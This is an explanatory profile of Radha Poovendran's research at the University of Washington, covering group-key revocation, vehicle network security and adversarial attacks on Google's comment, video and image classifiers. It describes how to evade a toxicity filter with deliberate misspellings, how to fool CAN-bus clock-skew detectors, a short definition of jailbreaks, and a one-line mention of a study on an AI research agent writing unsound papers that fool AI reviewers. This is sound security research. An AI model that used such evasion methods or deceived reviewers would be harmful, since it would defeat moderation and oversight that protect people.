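# Radha Poovendran: from network security to language model safety at the University of Washington

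## Education, posts and honours

Radha Poovendran is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle and the founding director of its Network Security Lab (NSL). He first studied encryption keys, the secret numbers that computers use to scramble and unscramble messages, and later the security of wireless networks and computer-controlled machinery. Since 2017 he and his students have also studied attacks on machine learning. People discussing AI safety mention him mainly because of the lab's papers on language models, most of them from 2023 onwards.

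A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, which it learns to do from an enormous body of existing text. This doesn't by itself teach the model to refuse requests, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful ones, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the model to answer a harmful request anyway. For example, it might hide the request inside a piece of fiction or spell it in an odd way that the safety training didn't cover.

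This kind of problem is familiar to security engineers. They have to plan for an adversary, someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail and adapts to its defences, whereas most engineers deal with accidents, such as storms or parts that wear out at measurable rates. Since no system can withstand an adversary with unlimited powers, security engineers start by writing down a threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, knows and can do. For a pay-television channel, the adversary might be a former subscriber who wants to keep watching, still has his old keys, and may pool them with other former subscribers. For a chatbot, it might be a member of the public who can type anything, as often as he likes, but can't see inside the model. Someone who has downloaded the model's files can do much more, so a defence that works well on a company's website may be useless once the files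 are public.

Poovendran spent much of his career on cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and power grids, that networked computers control. An adversary can do harm there without stealing data, because a false or late message can make the machinery malfunction.

His profile page at the University of Washington still describes his field as wireless and sensor network security, adversarial modelling, privacy and cyber-physical systems. It does not mention language models, though his publications have since moved into that area. A machine-compiled bibliography, *Radha Poovendran*, lists at least 291 of his papers from 1999 to 2025. *BadScientist*, one of the newest, examines whether an AI research agent can write unsound papers that fool AI reviewers.

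### From Maryland to Washington

Poovendran received his doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Maryland in 1999, with John Baras as his advisor. In his thesis, *Key Management for Secure Multicast Communications*, he studied how a group whose membership keeps changing can share one secret key without letting former members read new messages. In the acknowledgements, he thanks a contact at the Army Missile Command for supporting an earlier "landmark navigation project" and says he came to security through a course that Virgil Gligor taught at Maryland. Gligor sat on his thesis committee, as did Anthony Ephremides, whose suggestions led Poovendran to connect key distribution with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

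When Poovendran became a Fellow of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, the University of Maryland's *Alum Radha Poovendran named IEEE Fellow; department chair* (2015) quoted his former advisor, Baras, as saying "He introduced me to the area of network security". Baras added that he had put considerable effort into the field over the fifteen years since. The two accounts are compatible, since Poovendran could have learned the subject in Gligor's course and then introduced it to Baras. Congratulatory notices tend to be generous, so this one may slightly overstate Poovendran's role. Mani (2001), in *Authenticated Key Agreement in Dynamic Groups*, a Maryland master's thesis on a closely related problem, credits Baras with opening his mind to research in network security, and also acknowledges Poovendran's contribution. The thesis doesn't settle who introduced whom, but it shows that Baras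 was supervising work on group keys within two years of Poovendran's doctorate.

The sources disagree about when Poovendran joined the University of Washington. The university's *Radha Poovendran is UW EE's 24th IEEE Fellow* (2014) says that he had been a professor there since 2000, while Maryland's 2015 notice says that he joined the faculty in 2001. MIT's speaker biography, *Radha Poovendran*, also gives 2000, but it is imprecise about dates and, read literally, wrongly has him chairing the department from that year too. He may have started during the 2000–01 academic year, which would reconcile the two universities' dates, but this is a guess. Washington's account states that he founded the NSL in 2001.

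He was still an assistant professor in 2005. The University of Maryland's *Poovendran Promoted to Full Professor at Univ. of Washington* (2010) reported his promotion that September. By then he was also associate director for research at Washington's centre for information assurance (roughly, the protection of information and the systems that carry it), which he had helped to found. He chaired his department from January 2015 to December 2019, according to the University of Washington's *Professor Radha Poovendran to be UW lead for NSF-funded ACTION Institute* (2023). He was therefore chair when the lab turned to machine learning in 2017.

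Poovendran's work organising conferences and editing helps explain how a specialist in wireless security became known for cyber-physical systems. An older University of Maryland biography, *Poovendran, Radha*, records that he co-chaired the Association for Computing Machinery's first Conference on Wireless Network Security in 2008. He co-chaired a national workshop on computer-controlled transport systems in 2009 and was chief editor of a special issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE* on cyber-physical systems in 2012. In 2016 he led a workshop with the US National Science Foundation on research into "smart and connected communities". He took up his most recent appointment in 2023, as the University of Washington's lead in the ACTION Institute, a multi-university project on AI for cyberdefence.

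### The Network Security Lab

The NSL is a research group in the electrical and computer engineering department. Like most university labs, it consists of a professor, his doctoral students and collaborators elsewhere. In engineering, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work, often a student, while the head of the group tends to come last. Poovendran's name on a paper is therefore good evidence that the work came from his group or a collaboration with it, but much weaker evidence that the idea was his.

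The lab's funding can be traced only through individual awards. Most of the traceable money comes from the US government, much of it from the armed forces. Before the lab existed, NASA and the Army Research Laboratory helped pay for Poovendran's thesis. In Seattle, a three-year Army award started in June 2002, and a Navy award worth up to $100,000 a year for three years followed in 2004. The ACTION Institute has much more money, $20 million over five years from the NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM, but eleven universities share it and the announcement does not include a figure for Washington's part. The projects on Poovendran's profile page are still somewhat defence-oriented. ADAPT concerns advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. SOTERIA deals with the resilience of CAN, a standard way for the electronic parts of a vehicle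 to exchange messages.

Former students have gone into universities, the defence sector and industry, and the university's 2014 announcement names Microsoft, Boeing, Cisco and Google among their employers. Several are easy to trace:

- Patrick Tague finished his doctorate in 2009 and is an associate teaching professor at Carnegie Mellon. The profile Carnegie Mellon University's *Patrick Tague* credits him with having been the primary advisor of 11 PhD graduates, four of whom went on to professorships.
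- Andrew Clark finished in 2014. He taught at Worcester Polytechnic Institute before moving to St. Louis, where, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Andrew Clark*, he is an associate professor working on the security and control of cyber-physical systems. He won an NSF CAREER award of his own in 2020.
- Basel Alomair went to King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a research institution in Riyadh.

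Universities and prize committees chose to write about these graduates, so their careers are weak evidence of how a typical student of the lab fared. But Clark and Tague both run research on problems close to the ones they studied under Poovendran, which shows that the lab's subjects have spread.

### What the honours reward

Poovendran received most of his national awards early in his career. He was still a student in 1999 when the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, gave him his first, the inaugural Rising Star Award of its LUCITE programme. He thanked the agency for it in his thesis.

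The next three awards were grants, which means that the funders were betting on future work more than rewarding finished work. He received an NSF CAREER award in 2001. The University of Texas at Austin's *National Science Foundation grants six engineers CAREER awards* (2004) ranks the CAREER programme among the most prestigious sources of money for young faculty, and four of that university's own winners in 2004 averaged more than $400,000 each. (The size of Poovendran's grant may have been different.)

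The two military awards had narrower subjects. The Army Research Office's Young Investigator award was for "Information Assurance for Energy Constrained Wireless Sensor Networks" (University of Washington, *Poovendran named ARO Young Investigator*, 2002). These small sensors typically run on batteries, which encryption and extra messages drain, so a security scheme that runs easily on a desktop computer can use too much power for a sensor. Two years later, the Office of Naval Research chose him as one of 26 young investigators nationwide. His proposal was about routing and security in broadband wireless networks, particularly networks that organise themselves and use randomness as part of their protection (University of Washington, *EE prof Poovendran wins Young Investigator Award*, 2004).

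In 2005 he received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which the University of Washington describes as the US government's highest honour for scientists and engineers early in their careers. Like his earlier grants, it is awarded for potential, and the stated criterion is exceptional promise for leadership. There were 58 winners that year, four of them from the University of Washington. "We spent about 45 minutes with the president," Poovendran said after the ceremony, in the university's *White House gives Presidential Early Career Award to four UW profs* (2005). According to the older Maryland biography, all of these awards, from 1999 to 2005, recognised his research on "multi-user wireless security".

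Poovendran became a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences in 2007. The honours list on his profile page gives this item as the Kavli Frontiers of Science Symposium, a meeting that the Academy holds for promising younger scientists. Participants receive the title of fellow, but this does not make them members of the Academy.

Biographies of Poovendran also mention the 2010 William C. Carter Award, which the IEEE and the International Federation for Information Processing give for work on dependable computing. His doctoral student Basel Alomair won it, as the University of Washington's *Basel Alomair wins William C. Carter Award* (2010) reports. Until a rule change in 2016, the award went to a paper based on a dissertation rather than to the dissertation itself, and the student had to be the paper's first author, according to DSN's *William C. Carter Award*, on the website of the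 conference that presents the prize. The awarding body's list, IEEE TCFT and IFIP WG 10.4's *The William C. Carter PhD Dissertation Award in Dependability*, gives four authors for the 2010 paper: Alomair, Clark, Jorge Cuellar of Siemens, and Poovendran. Poovendran's profile page accurately calls it a "Carter Award Paper", but shorter versions of his biography can give the impression that he won the prize himself.

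The paper is a good example of the lab's work in those years. It concerns RFID tags, the small radio labels in passes and on goods that identify themselves when a reader queries them. If a tag always sends the same number, anyone with a reader can follow the person carrying it. The usual remedy is to make each reply look different, but then the legitimate reader can't immediately tell which tag sent it. Alomair, Clark and colleagues point out in *Scalable RFID Systems* that most privacy-preserving protocols therefore make the reader search through every tag in the system to identify one. In another class of protocols, the number of search steps grows with the logarithm of the number of tags, so a million tags would take around 20 steps if each step halves the candidates. The winning paper offers a protocol whose identification time doesn't grow with the number of tags.

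Poovendran became an IEEE Fellow on 1 January 2015, cited "for contributions to security in cyber-physical systems". The title rewards a record of contributions, unlike his early awards, and fewer than one in a thousand of IEEE's voting members receive it in any year. The University of Washington dates his group's work in that area of security to 2002. Maryland's electrical and computer engineering department made him a distinguished alumnus in 2016.

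That 2016 award is the latest on his profile page, so all the honours listed there predate the lab's first machine learning papers. They are good evidence of his standing in network and cyber-physical security, but weak evidence of the quality of his AI research, which has to be judged from the papers themselves. The page still listed him as professor as of July 2026, and there is no sign of a new post or honour in 2025 or 2026.

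## Protecting group keys, wireless networks and physical systems

### Removing a member from a group

A company that sells real-time stock quotes sends the same data to all its subscribers. If the subscribers share one secret, the session key, the company has to encrypt each message only once. But a subscriber who leaves still knows the session key, so the company has to replace it and get the new one to everybody else over a channel that he can still hear. This is the main problem in Poovendran's 1999 thesis.

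Two simple solutions work badly. The company could give all subscribers a second shared key, used only for delivering new session keys, but the departing subscriber would have that key too. It could instead give each subscriber a private key, which makes removal safe, but in a group of a million the company would have to encrypt the new session key almost a million times.

The key tree is a compromise that two other teams had proposed independently before the thesis. It is laid out like the chart of a knockout tournament, and every place in the chart has its own key. In a group of eight, the members occupy the eight bottom places, and each holds the keys on his path to the top. Member 1 therefore has a private key, one shared with member 2, one shared by members 1 to 4, and the root key, which everyone has. He also has the session key.

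Revocation means removing a member and replacing every key he held. To revoke member 1, the controller works upwards:

- It sends member 2 a new pair key, encrypted with member 2's private key.
- It sends out a new four-member key twice, encrypted once with the new pair key and once with the key that members 3 and 4 already share.
- It sends out a new root key twice, once for each half of the tree.
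- It sends everyone the new session key, encrypted with the new root key.

That makes six encryptions, barely fewer than the seven needed to contact the remaining members one by one. But the number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of a million needs about 40.

### How many keys each member should hold

The earlier trees gave every member the same number of keys. Poovendran asked whether this is the best arrangement when some members are more likely to be removed than others. A trial subscriber, for example, may be much more likely to leave than a long-standing one. The controller has to cancel all of a departing member's keys, so it makes sense to give the members most likely to leave shorter paths in the tree, and so fewer keys.

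There is a limit to how many short paths a tree can have. In a binary tree, where each branch splits in two, a member placed one step below the root uses up half of the tree. If member $i$ holds $l_i$ keys besides the session key and the root key, and each branch splits into $d$, the limit is the Kraft inequality:

$$\sum_i d^{-l_i} \le 1$$

Let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ is the next one removed. The average number of keys to cancel, leaving out the two that everyone shares, is $\sum_i p_i l_i$. Poovendran minimised this subject to the Kraft inequality and found that member $i$ should hold $-\log_d p_i$ keys besides the shared two. The average is then

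$$H_d = -\sum_i p_i \log_d p_i$$

which is the entropy of revocation, a measure of how uncertain the controller is about who will go next. The mathematics is the same as in data compression, where common letters get short codes and rare letters get long ones.

For example, take four members in a binary tree:

| Probability of being the next removed | Keys in the best tree | Keys in a balanced tree |
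|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average weighted by probability** | **1.75** | **2** |
| **Plain average per member** | **2.25** | **2** |

The best tree saves a quarter of a key per revocation but doesn't reduce storage, although the thesis often describes the weighted average as the number of keys that members hold. Members of the uneven tree store more keys on average (2.25 against 2), and the controller stores the same number either way, because any full binary tree with four members has seven keys.

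The probabilities also have to be roughly right. If all four members were equally likely to leave, the uneven tree would require an average of 2.25 keys per revocation, more than the balanced one. With 1,000 equally likely leavers, the most lopsided binary tree needs about 500 keys per revocation, while a balanced one needs about 12, counting the shared keys in both cases. In his conclusion, Poovendran lists estimating these probabilities among the open questions. Keys also come in whole numbers, so rounding can raise the average by up to one key.

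He also assumes that revocations are independent of one another and that the group's size is fixed. Neither assumption fits a subscription service very well, because many people cancel at the same time when a season ends or a price goes up, and new customers keep arriving. Poovendran concedes that a fixed group size describes at best a snapshot of a real group. The result is therefore a benchmark for judging a tree at one moment, not a procedure for maintaining one as members join and leave.

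### Two members who hold every key

The more practical finding of the thesis is a flaw in two rival schemes, one from researchers at IBM, that reduce the number of keys the controller stores. With eight members, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, these schemes use only six keys besides the shared ones, because each of the three digits has one key for members with a 0 there and another for members with a 1. Member 010 holds the 0-keys for the first and third digits and the 1-key for the second. For a million members, the controller needs about 40 such keys, while an ordinary key tree needs about two million.

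But members 000 and 111 hold all six keys between them. If they pool their keys after leaving, they can read every update that the controller sends with those keys. To prevent this when removing both at once, the controller must contact the other six members one at a time, because none of the six keys is safe to use.

The same is true of any two members with opposite numbers, which is one pair in seven in a group of eight. Such pairs are much rarer in large groups, but a few more colluding members can do the same. In a group of about a million, ten members chosen at random would together hold all 40 keys about 96% of the time, so an adversary could probably get every key by buying ten subscriptions.

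These schemes satisfy the Kraft inequality, since eight members with three keys each give $8 \times 2^{-3} = 1$. The inequality doesn't prevent collusion because it only concerns how many keys each member holds, not which ones. Poovendran and Baras (1999), in *An Information Theoretic Approach for Design and Analysis of Rooted-Tree Based Multicast*, give an example with four members and four keys, where each member lacks a different key. The sum is 1/2, and the controller can safely remove any one member by using the key that member lacks, but any two members together have all four keys. To prevent collusion, a scheme must ensure that no member's keys all appear among the keys of the others. An ordinary key tree does this by giving each member a private key.

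The thesis is less convincing on a problem that Ran Canetti and colleagues had posed at the Eurocrypt conference that year. They reduced the controller's storage by grouping members into clusters, and conjectured that clusters of about $\log N$ members were optimal for a group of $N$ if the number of messages also had to stay around $\log N$. Poovendran's answer was to use larger clusters, which need less storage. By the formulas in his thesis, however, larger clusters also need more messages per revocation, up to one for nearly every member when the whole group is a single cluster. His answer therefore stays within the original message limit only if the clusters are modestly larger, which reduces storage by a constant factor.

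### Hiding a car in a group

Cars in a vehicular network broadcast to whoever is nearby, whereas a key tree has a controller that knows who belongs to the group. Each car is meant to announce its position regularly so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Anyone with receivers along the road can also collect these messages and follow a particular car from home to work. In *AMOEBA*, Sampigethaya, Li and colleagues (2007) tried to make this tracking harder. Krishna Sampigethaya is the first of the paper's four authors and Poovendran is the last.

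Giving cars pseudonyms and changing them often does little by itself to prevent tracking. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and broadcasts ten times a second moves three metres between messages. If one pseudonym vanishes and another appears three metres further along the same lane, a listener can be fairly sure that both belong to the same car. Tracking is easier still because cars keep to lanes and drive at predictable speeds.

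So the car should also stop transmitting for a random time before it resumes under its new pseudonym. According to *Context-based Pseudonym Changing Scheme for Vehicular Adhoc Networks* (2016), a later paper on the same problem, this works when the silence is long enough and several cars are silent together, but long silences make safety applications less accurate.

AMOEBA eases this conflict by grouping cars that are close together and moving at similar speeds. One car in each group becomes the leader, and its broadcasts represent the whole group, so the others can stay silent for longer than a lone car safely could. When one of them starts transmitting again under a new pseudonym, a listener has to work out which of the silent cars it is. The leader can also forward its members' requests for location-based services, such as a search for the nearest petrol station, so that the service provider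 doesn't learn which car made them.

The authors evaluated the scheme by simulating traffic on freeways and city streets, with two kinds of adversary that listen but don't interfere. Simulation was a reasonable choice in 2007, when few cars had suitable radios, but the measured protection depends on the simulated traffic. A car on an empty road has no group to hide in. The leader also gets little privacy while it leads, because it has to keep transmitting.

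### Choosing which nodes to control

Part of the lab's work on cyber-physical systems is about choosing which members of a network to control directly. The operator of a fleet of drones, for example, usually can't steer every drone, so he steers a few and the rest adjust to their neighbours. Checking every possible choice quickly becomes impractical, as there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 drones out of 100.

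*Submodularity in Dynamics and Control of Networked Systems* (2016), a book by Andrew Clark, Basel Alomair, Linda Bushnell and Poovendran, approaches such problems through diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ measure how well the network performs when the operator controls the set of nodes $S$. The function is submodular if adding a node $v$ to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

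$$f(S \cup \{v\}) - f(S) \ge f(T \cup \{v\}) - f(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } v \notin T$$

In a row of five drones, each drone's error might equal the number of links between it and the nearest controlled drone. If the operator controls only drone 3, the errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, a total of 6. Adding drone 2 reduces the total to 4. But if the operator already controls drones 1 and 3, adding drone 2 only reduces the total from 4 to 3, because drone 1's error is already 0.

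When returns diminish, a simple greedy method works reasonably well. The operator picks the node that helps most, then the one that helps most given the first, and so on. Picking 10 nodes out of 100 this way takes 955 comparisons. The result may not be the best possible. With two picks in the row of five, the method starts with drone 3 and ends with a total error of 4, whereas drones 2 and 4 would have given 3.

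There is a limit to how bad it can be, which George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978. Suppose the operator may pick $k$ nodes. The $k$ nodes of the best set would together close the whole gap between the current performance and the best possible, so, given diminishing returns, at least one of them would close $1/k$ of it alone. The greedy pick does at least as well as that one. After $k$ picks the remaining gap is therefore at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original, which is always below $1/e$, or about 37%. Greedy selection thus achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, and often much more. (In the row of five, if each drone starts with an error of 5 when none is controlled, it achieves 21 out of a possible 22.)

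The 63% guarantee holds only if adding a node never makes things worse and the goal is submodular, which requires a separate proof for each goal. One goal that qualifies is limiting the errors that noisy links introduce among the nodes that follow their neighbours. With that proof, the operator gets the guarantee without knowing the best choice.

### An impostor on the car's network

The lab's car studies deal with a much more concrete adversary, one who breaks into a car's computers. A modern car has many of these small computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine, brakes, steering and other parts. They commonly communicate over CAN, the vehicle network standard. Every unit receives every message, and each message has an identifier but no proof of who sent it. An adversary who has broken into two units can silence one and use the other to send messages with the silenced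 unit's identifier. Because these messages arrive at the usual rate, a detector that only counts messages can't detect the attack.

Other researchers had proposed detecting such impostors by their clocks. Each unit has a quartz crystal that runs slightly fast or slow, usually by no more than a few hundred parts per million. This deviation, called clock skew, stays nearly constant. Most CAN messages are periodic, so a receiver can estimate the sender's skew from when they arrive, and a sudden change suggests that a different unit has started sending the messages.

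Sagong, Ying and colleagues (2017), in *Cloaking the Clock*, showed how to fool this detector. The adversary can't change his crystal, but the receiver detects only when messages arrive, and the adversary's software controls when they are sent. He measures the interval between the victim's messages on his own clock and then transmits at that interval. In one test the victim sent a message every 100 milliseconds, which the attacking unit measured as 100.04. When the attacking unit transmitted every 100 milliseconds by its own clock, the estimated skew jumped from about −119 to 275 parts per million. When it added the extra 40 microseconds to each interval, the estimate hardly changed.

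The team tested the attack on a bench network of three Arduino-based units and on the University of Washington's EcoCAR, a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro donated by General Motors and converted into a hybrid by university researchers. The car's network carries at least 2,500 messages a second. The researchers collected 3.7 hours of attack data on the bench and 8.5 hours on the car, and cut each set into segments to simulate 100 attacks. All of the attacks evaded both the leading clock-based detector and the researchers' own improved one, which was based on the Network Time Protocol that computers use to synchronise their clocks.

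I think the paper's most informative numbers are the ones for how precise the imitation has to be.

On the car, the older detector missed any attack whose added delay was between −1,029 and +1,021 microseconds, a window of about two milliseconds. The team's detector narrowed this window to 10.5 microseconds after 40 seconds of attack messages and to 3 microseconds after two minutes, but the attacking hardware could still produce a delay within it.

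The tests were easier for the adversary than a real attack would be. The car was parked, and the researchers fed recorded messages to the detectors and assumed that the first false message arrived exactly when the victim's next one was due. They also tested a second kind of detector, which checks whether the timing of two messages from the same unit varies together. The adversary can imitate this correlation by transmitting right after the companion message. A typical detector of this kind raises an alarm when the correlation falls below 0.8. The correlation stayed above 0.9 on the car, but on the bench it was only 0.76 by the older detector's measurements, low enough to set off an alarm. *Shape of the Cloak* (2018) later analyzed the attack formally.

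### TACAN's hidden signature

A secret key is harder to imitate than a clock, but a CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, and many networks are too busy for extra messages. *TACAN* (2019), by Ying, Conti, Giuseppe Bernieri and Poovendran, gets around these limits by having the car's own units use covert channels, which hide information in traffic that seems ordinary and are normally used by spies and malware.

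Each unit shares a secret key with a trusted monitor on the network. It regularly computes a short code from the key and a counter that only goes up, and hides the counter and code in its normal messages. The monitor does the same computation and raises an alarm if the code is wrong or missing. Copying an old code doesn't work, because the counter has since increased.

TACAN can hide the bits in three ways. In the simplest timing channel, a unit sends its messages slightly late for a 0 and slightly early for a 1, and repeats each bit over several messages so that the monitor can average out the noise. In another timing channel, the small shifts add up and the monitor reads the total. The last channel overwrites the lowest bit or two of a sensor reading, such as wheel speed, where the loss of accuracy should hardly matter.

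The team tested the timing channels with two Raspberry Pi computers plugged into the EcoCAR, and with recorded traffic from that car and a 2010 Toyota Camry. They shifted message timing by 2% of the interval between messages, or 0.2 milliseconds for a message sent every 10 milliseconds. With each bit spread over four messages, a 36-bit authentication message and its markers took 1.6 seconds to send. Error rates varied with how noisy each message's timing was. With six repetitions, the simplest channel got fewer than 0.1% of bits wrong for all six kinds of message tested, and the accumulating channel got at most 0.42% wrong. For the sensor channel, the team gives the error rate of an ordinary CAN bus, about three bits in a billion.

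Even these low error rates matter, because one wrong bit makes a whole authentication message fail. If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.1% per bit would make about 3.5% of 36-bit messages fail, and 0.42% would make about 14% fail. At six repetitions and 10 milliseconds per message, a monitor that raised an alarm at every failure could then give a false alarm about once a minute. It would have to tolerate some failures, which would also give an adversary some room to act undetected.

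The experiments also measured only whether the hidden bits arrive, so the claim that TACAN catches impostors rests on its design. Without the key, an adversary has to guess the code, and with an 8-bit code each guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. This assumes that he can't use the secure chip holding the key, even on a unit he has taken over. That is a strong assumption, because the unit's software needs to get codes from the chip, and an adversary who controls the software might be able to get them too. A longer version, *Covert Channel-Based Transmitter Authentication in Controller Area Networks* (2019), replaces the accumulating channel with a hybrid one but still relies on keys in a secure chip.

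## Machine learning under attack, 2017 to 2023

An adversary can often attack a machine learning system just by sending it an input, whereas attacking a car's network requires first breaking into one of its computers. Anyone can send an input if a company offers the system to the public. In early 2017 Poovendran's lab tested three public systems from Google, which scored comments, labelled videos and labelled images. Hossein Hosseini, a doctoral student, led all three studies.

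The tests used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine learning system misjudges them but a person does not. They are possible because a system learns whatever patterns separated its training examples, and people may rely on different ones. A comment filter trained on thousands of insults containing "idiot" may have learned very little about "idiiot", which a reader understands at once.

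### Misspelled insults

Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, scores how toxic a comment is, meaning roughly how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. Its developers trained it on comments that panels of ten people had rated. Jigsaw opened a demonstration website on 23 February 2017. Four days later, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed how to get abusive comments past the tool.

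Their adversary can't see the model or its training data but can try different spellings and read the scores. The team took nine phrases from the website. One, which called anyone who disagreed about climate change an idiot, scored 84%. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" cut the score to 20%. With similar typos, dots and spaces, the team lowered the scores of all nine phrases from 79–91% to 2–20%. A misspelling that worked in one phrase also worked in others, so an adversary could compile a dictionary of them.

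The system also raised false alarms. When the team changed the climate phrase to "you're not an idiot", it still scored 73%. Adding "not" reversed the meaning but lowered the score by only 11 points, while a stray letter lowered it by 64 without changing the meaning. The nine negated phrases scored between 65% and 84%. A website that blocked everything scoring above 50% would have blocked all nine of them and let through all nine disguised insults.

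Hosseini and colleagues suggested three remedies, and pointed out problems with the first two:

- Developers could train the model on misspelled insults, but they can't list every variant of every word.
- A spell-checker could correct comments before the model scores them, though this might cause more false alarms.
- The website could temporarily block users whose comments repeatedly fail. This wouldn't stop an adversary who builds his dictionary on the demonstration site and then posts each comment only once.

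None of these deals with negation.

Nine phrases are enough to prove the weakness existed, but not to show how common it was. The team looked for misspellings that worked, and noted that the system was somewhat robust to random ones. Jigsaw's developers had also said the system was at an early stage, and had published models and data so that others could look for weaknesses.

Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Researchers had also come to use Perspective as a measurement tool, including for evaluating language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from its loss.

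### An Audi among the animals

The second target was a Google service that labels the contents of videos. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, inserted the same unrelated picture into a video every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at the usual frame rate. The service had correctly labelled a video about animals "animal", "wildlife" and "zoo", but after the insertion it returned only labels related to the picture, including "Audi" with 98% confidence.

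The team got the same result with all twelve combinations of three sample videos and four pictures. To change the labels for every scene as well, they had to insert the picture once a second. They couldn't see how the service worked internally, but a likely explanation is that it analysed only a sample of the frames, which included the inserted pictures. If so, the fault was in how the service chose frames, and a better image classifier wouldn't have fixed it. The team called the alteration hardly noticeable, but they didn't test it on viewers, who might well see a flicker.

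### Noise in images

In the third study, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran added random specks to photographs. Each pixel has three colour values, and they set a random share of these values to either the minimum or the maximum, starting at 5% and adding 5 points at a time until every label was wrong. On 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. At 10%, Google's service labelled a teapot "biology". Preventing the service from detecting faces took more noise, 23.8% on average over 40 portraits.

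This is a lot of noise for an adversarial example. If the three colour values change independently, 14.25% noise alters about 37% of the pixels, though people could still recognise the objects. Most adversarial examples require a careful search for the right change, but this noise was random. The team argued that this made the weakness more serious, because rain or a poor sensor might trigger it without any adversary.

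Filtering out the noise before the image reached the service largely solved the problem. The team gives no accuracy figure but reports that restored images got mostly the same labels as the originals. In their example, the service labeled a noisy picture of a gazelle "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". After filtering, all eight original labels returned, each within one percentage point of its original confidence. But the researchers matched the filter to the kind of noise they had added, and their simulated adversary didn't adapt to the filter. A real adversary could try an alteration that the filter doesn't remove.

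This is the best measurement of the three studies, with 100 images and no failures at the highest noise level, but it covers only the version of the service running on 7 April 2017. Two years later, *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported that the service had become more robust to altered inputs, but that rotation alone could still change an image's labels.

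### "Benign settings"

After the Perspective study, Poovendran, then chair of his department, told the University of Washington that "machine learning systems are generally designed to yield the best performance in benign settings." He said that designing a system for such settings and then deploying it among adversaries "can have devastating consequences."

The first part was already a familiar view in computer security, and the Perspective paper cites work on the security of machine learning from as early as 2006. It applies especially well to a comment filter, which has adversaries among its users from the first day because it exists to catch abuse. "Devastating" seems too strong for that case, though. The New York Times, for example, planned to use Perspective to flag comments for human moderators, who could catch some of its mistakes. The word fits better if vehicles or weapons are designed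 in the same way.

The university's article also mentions a recent grant that Poovendran led under MURI, a Defense Department programme for multidisciplinary research, and calls adversarial machine learning a significant part of it. This is almost certainly ADAPT, the lab's project on advanced persistent threats. University of Maryland's *Alumnus Radha Poovendran is PI for cybersecurity MURI grant* gives ADAPT's budget as $7.5 million over five years and dates the announcement to April 2016. The emphasis had shifted since then. UW ECE's *UW EE Wins $7.5 Million MURI Grant to Defend Advanced Cyberattacks* (2016) describes machine learning as one of the tools for defending a network and does not mention attacks on machine learning itself.

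### A game against a patient intruder

ADAPT's main idea was to treat a long intrusion as a game. The intruder wants to move undetected from program to program until he reaches valuable data. The defender can follow suspicious data through the computer by tagging whatever arrives from a risky source, such as the network, and everything it mixes with. The defender can also stop a tagged flow at chosen points and inspect it. But most tagged flows are harmless, and inspecting all of them would slow the computer down.

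*A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) modelled an attack with several stages, in which the defender decides what to tag, where to inspect and which security rules to apply. The model assumed that inspections are always right, but a later version in *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) allows for mistakes. Both teams included researchers from Georgia Tech, one of the ADAPT partners.

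In the 2020 game, the computer is a map whose points are programs and files and whose arrows are flows of information between them. The players take turns. The intruder moves along an arrow or gives up, and the defender inspects one flow or none. The defender's payoff is

$$U_D = \alpha\,p_{\text{caught}} - \beta\,(p_{\text{reached}} + p_{\text{false}}) - \text{cost of inspections}$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward for catching the intruder and $\beta$ is the loss if he reaches his target. The defender suffers the same loss if he stops an innocent flow by mistake, because the game then ends with the intruder still free.

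The team looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They proved that the defender should inspect at a minimum cut, the set of points that covers every route from an entrance to a target with the least inspection work. If every route to the password file runs through one of two programs, inspecting at those two covers them all. But if one of the two is very busy, inspecting at three quiet programs further back may take less work. The intruder picks a route that crosses the cut only once.

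The defender also has to randomise, since he can inspect only one flow per turn. If there are $W$ tagged flows and $r$ points in the cut, he inspects at each point with probability $1/\min(W, r)$.

To test this, the researchers used logs from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the attackers used stolen credentials to copy sensitive files. The resulting map had 299 points and 6,398 arrows, but the minimum cut had two points, one of which was `sudo`, the program that gives users administrator powers.

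They then compared the game's strategy with a list of expert rules on the route the attackers had taken. The rules placed three inspections on that route, and the game's strategy placed one. The team assumed that each inspection catches the intruder 80% of the time, so three would catch him about 99% of the time if the misses are independent. The rules therefore did better when inspection added little overhead. The game's strategy did better when the overhead was high, because its inspection point handled only 0.6% of all flows, while one of the rules' points handled 17%.

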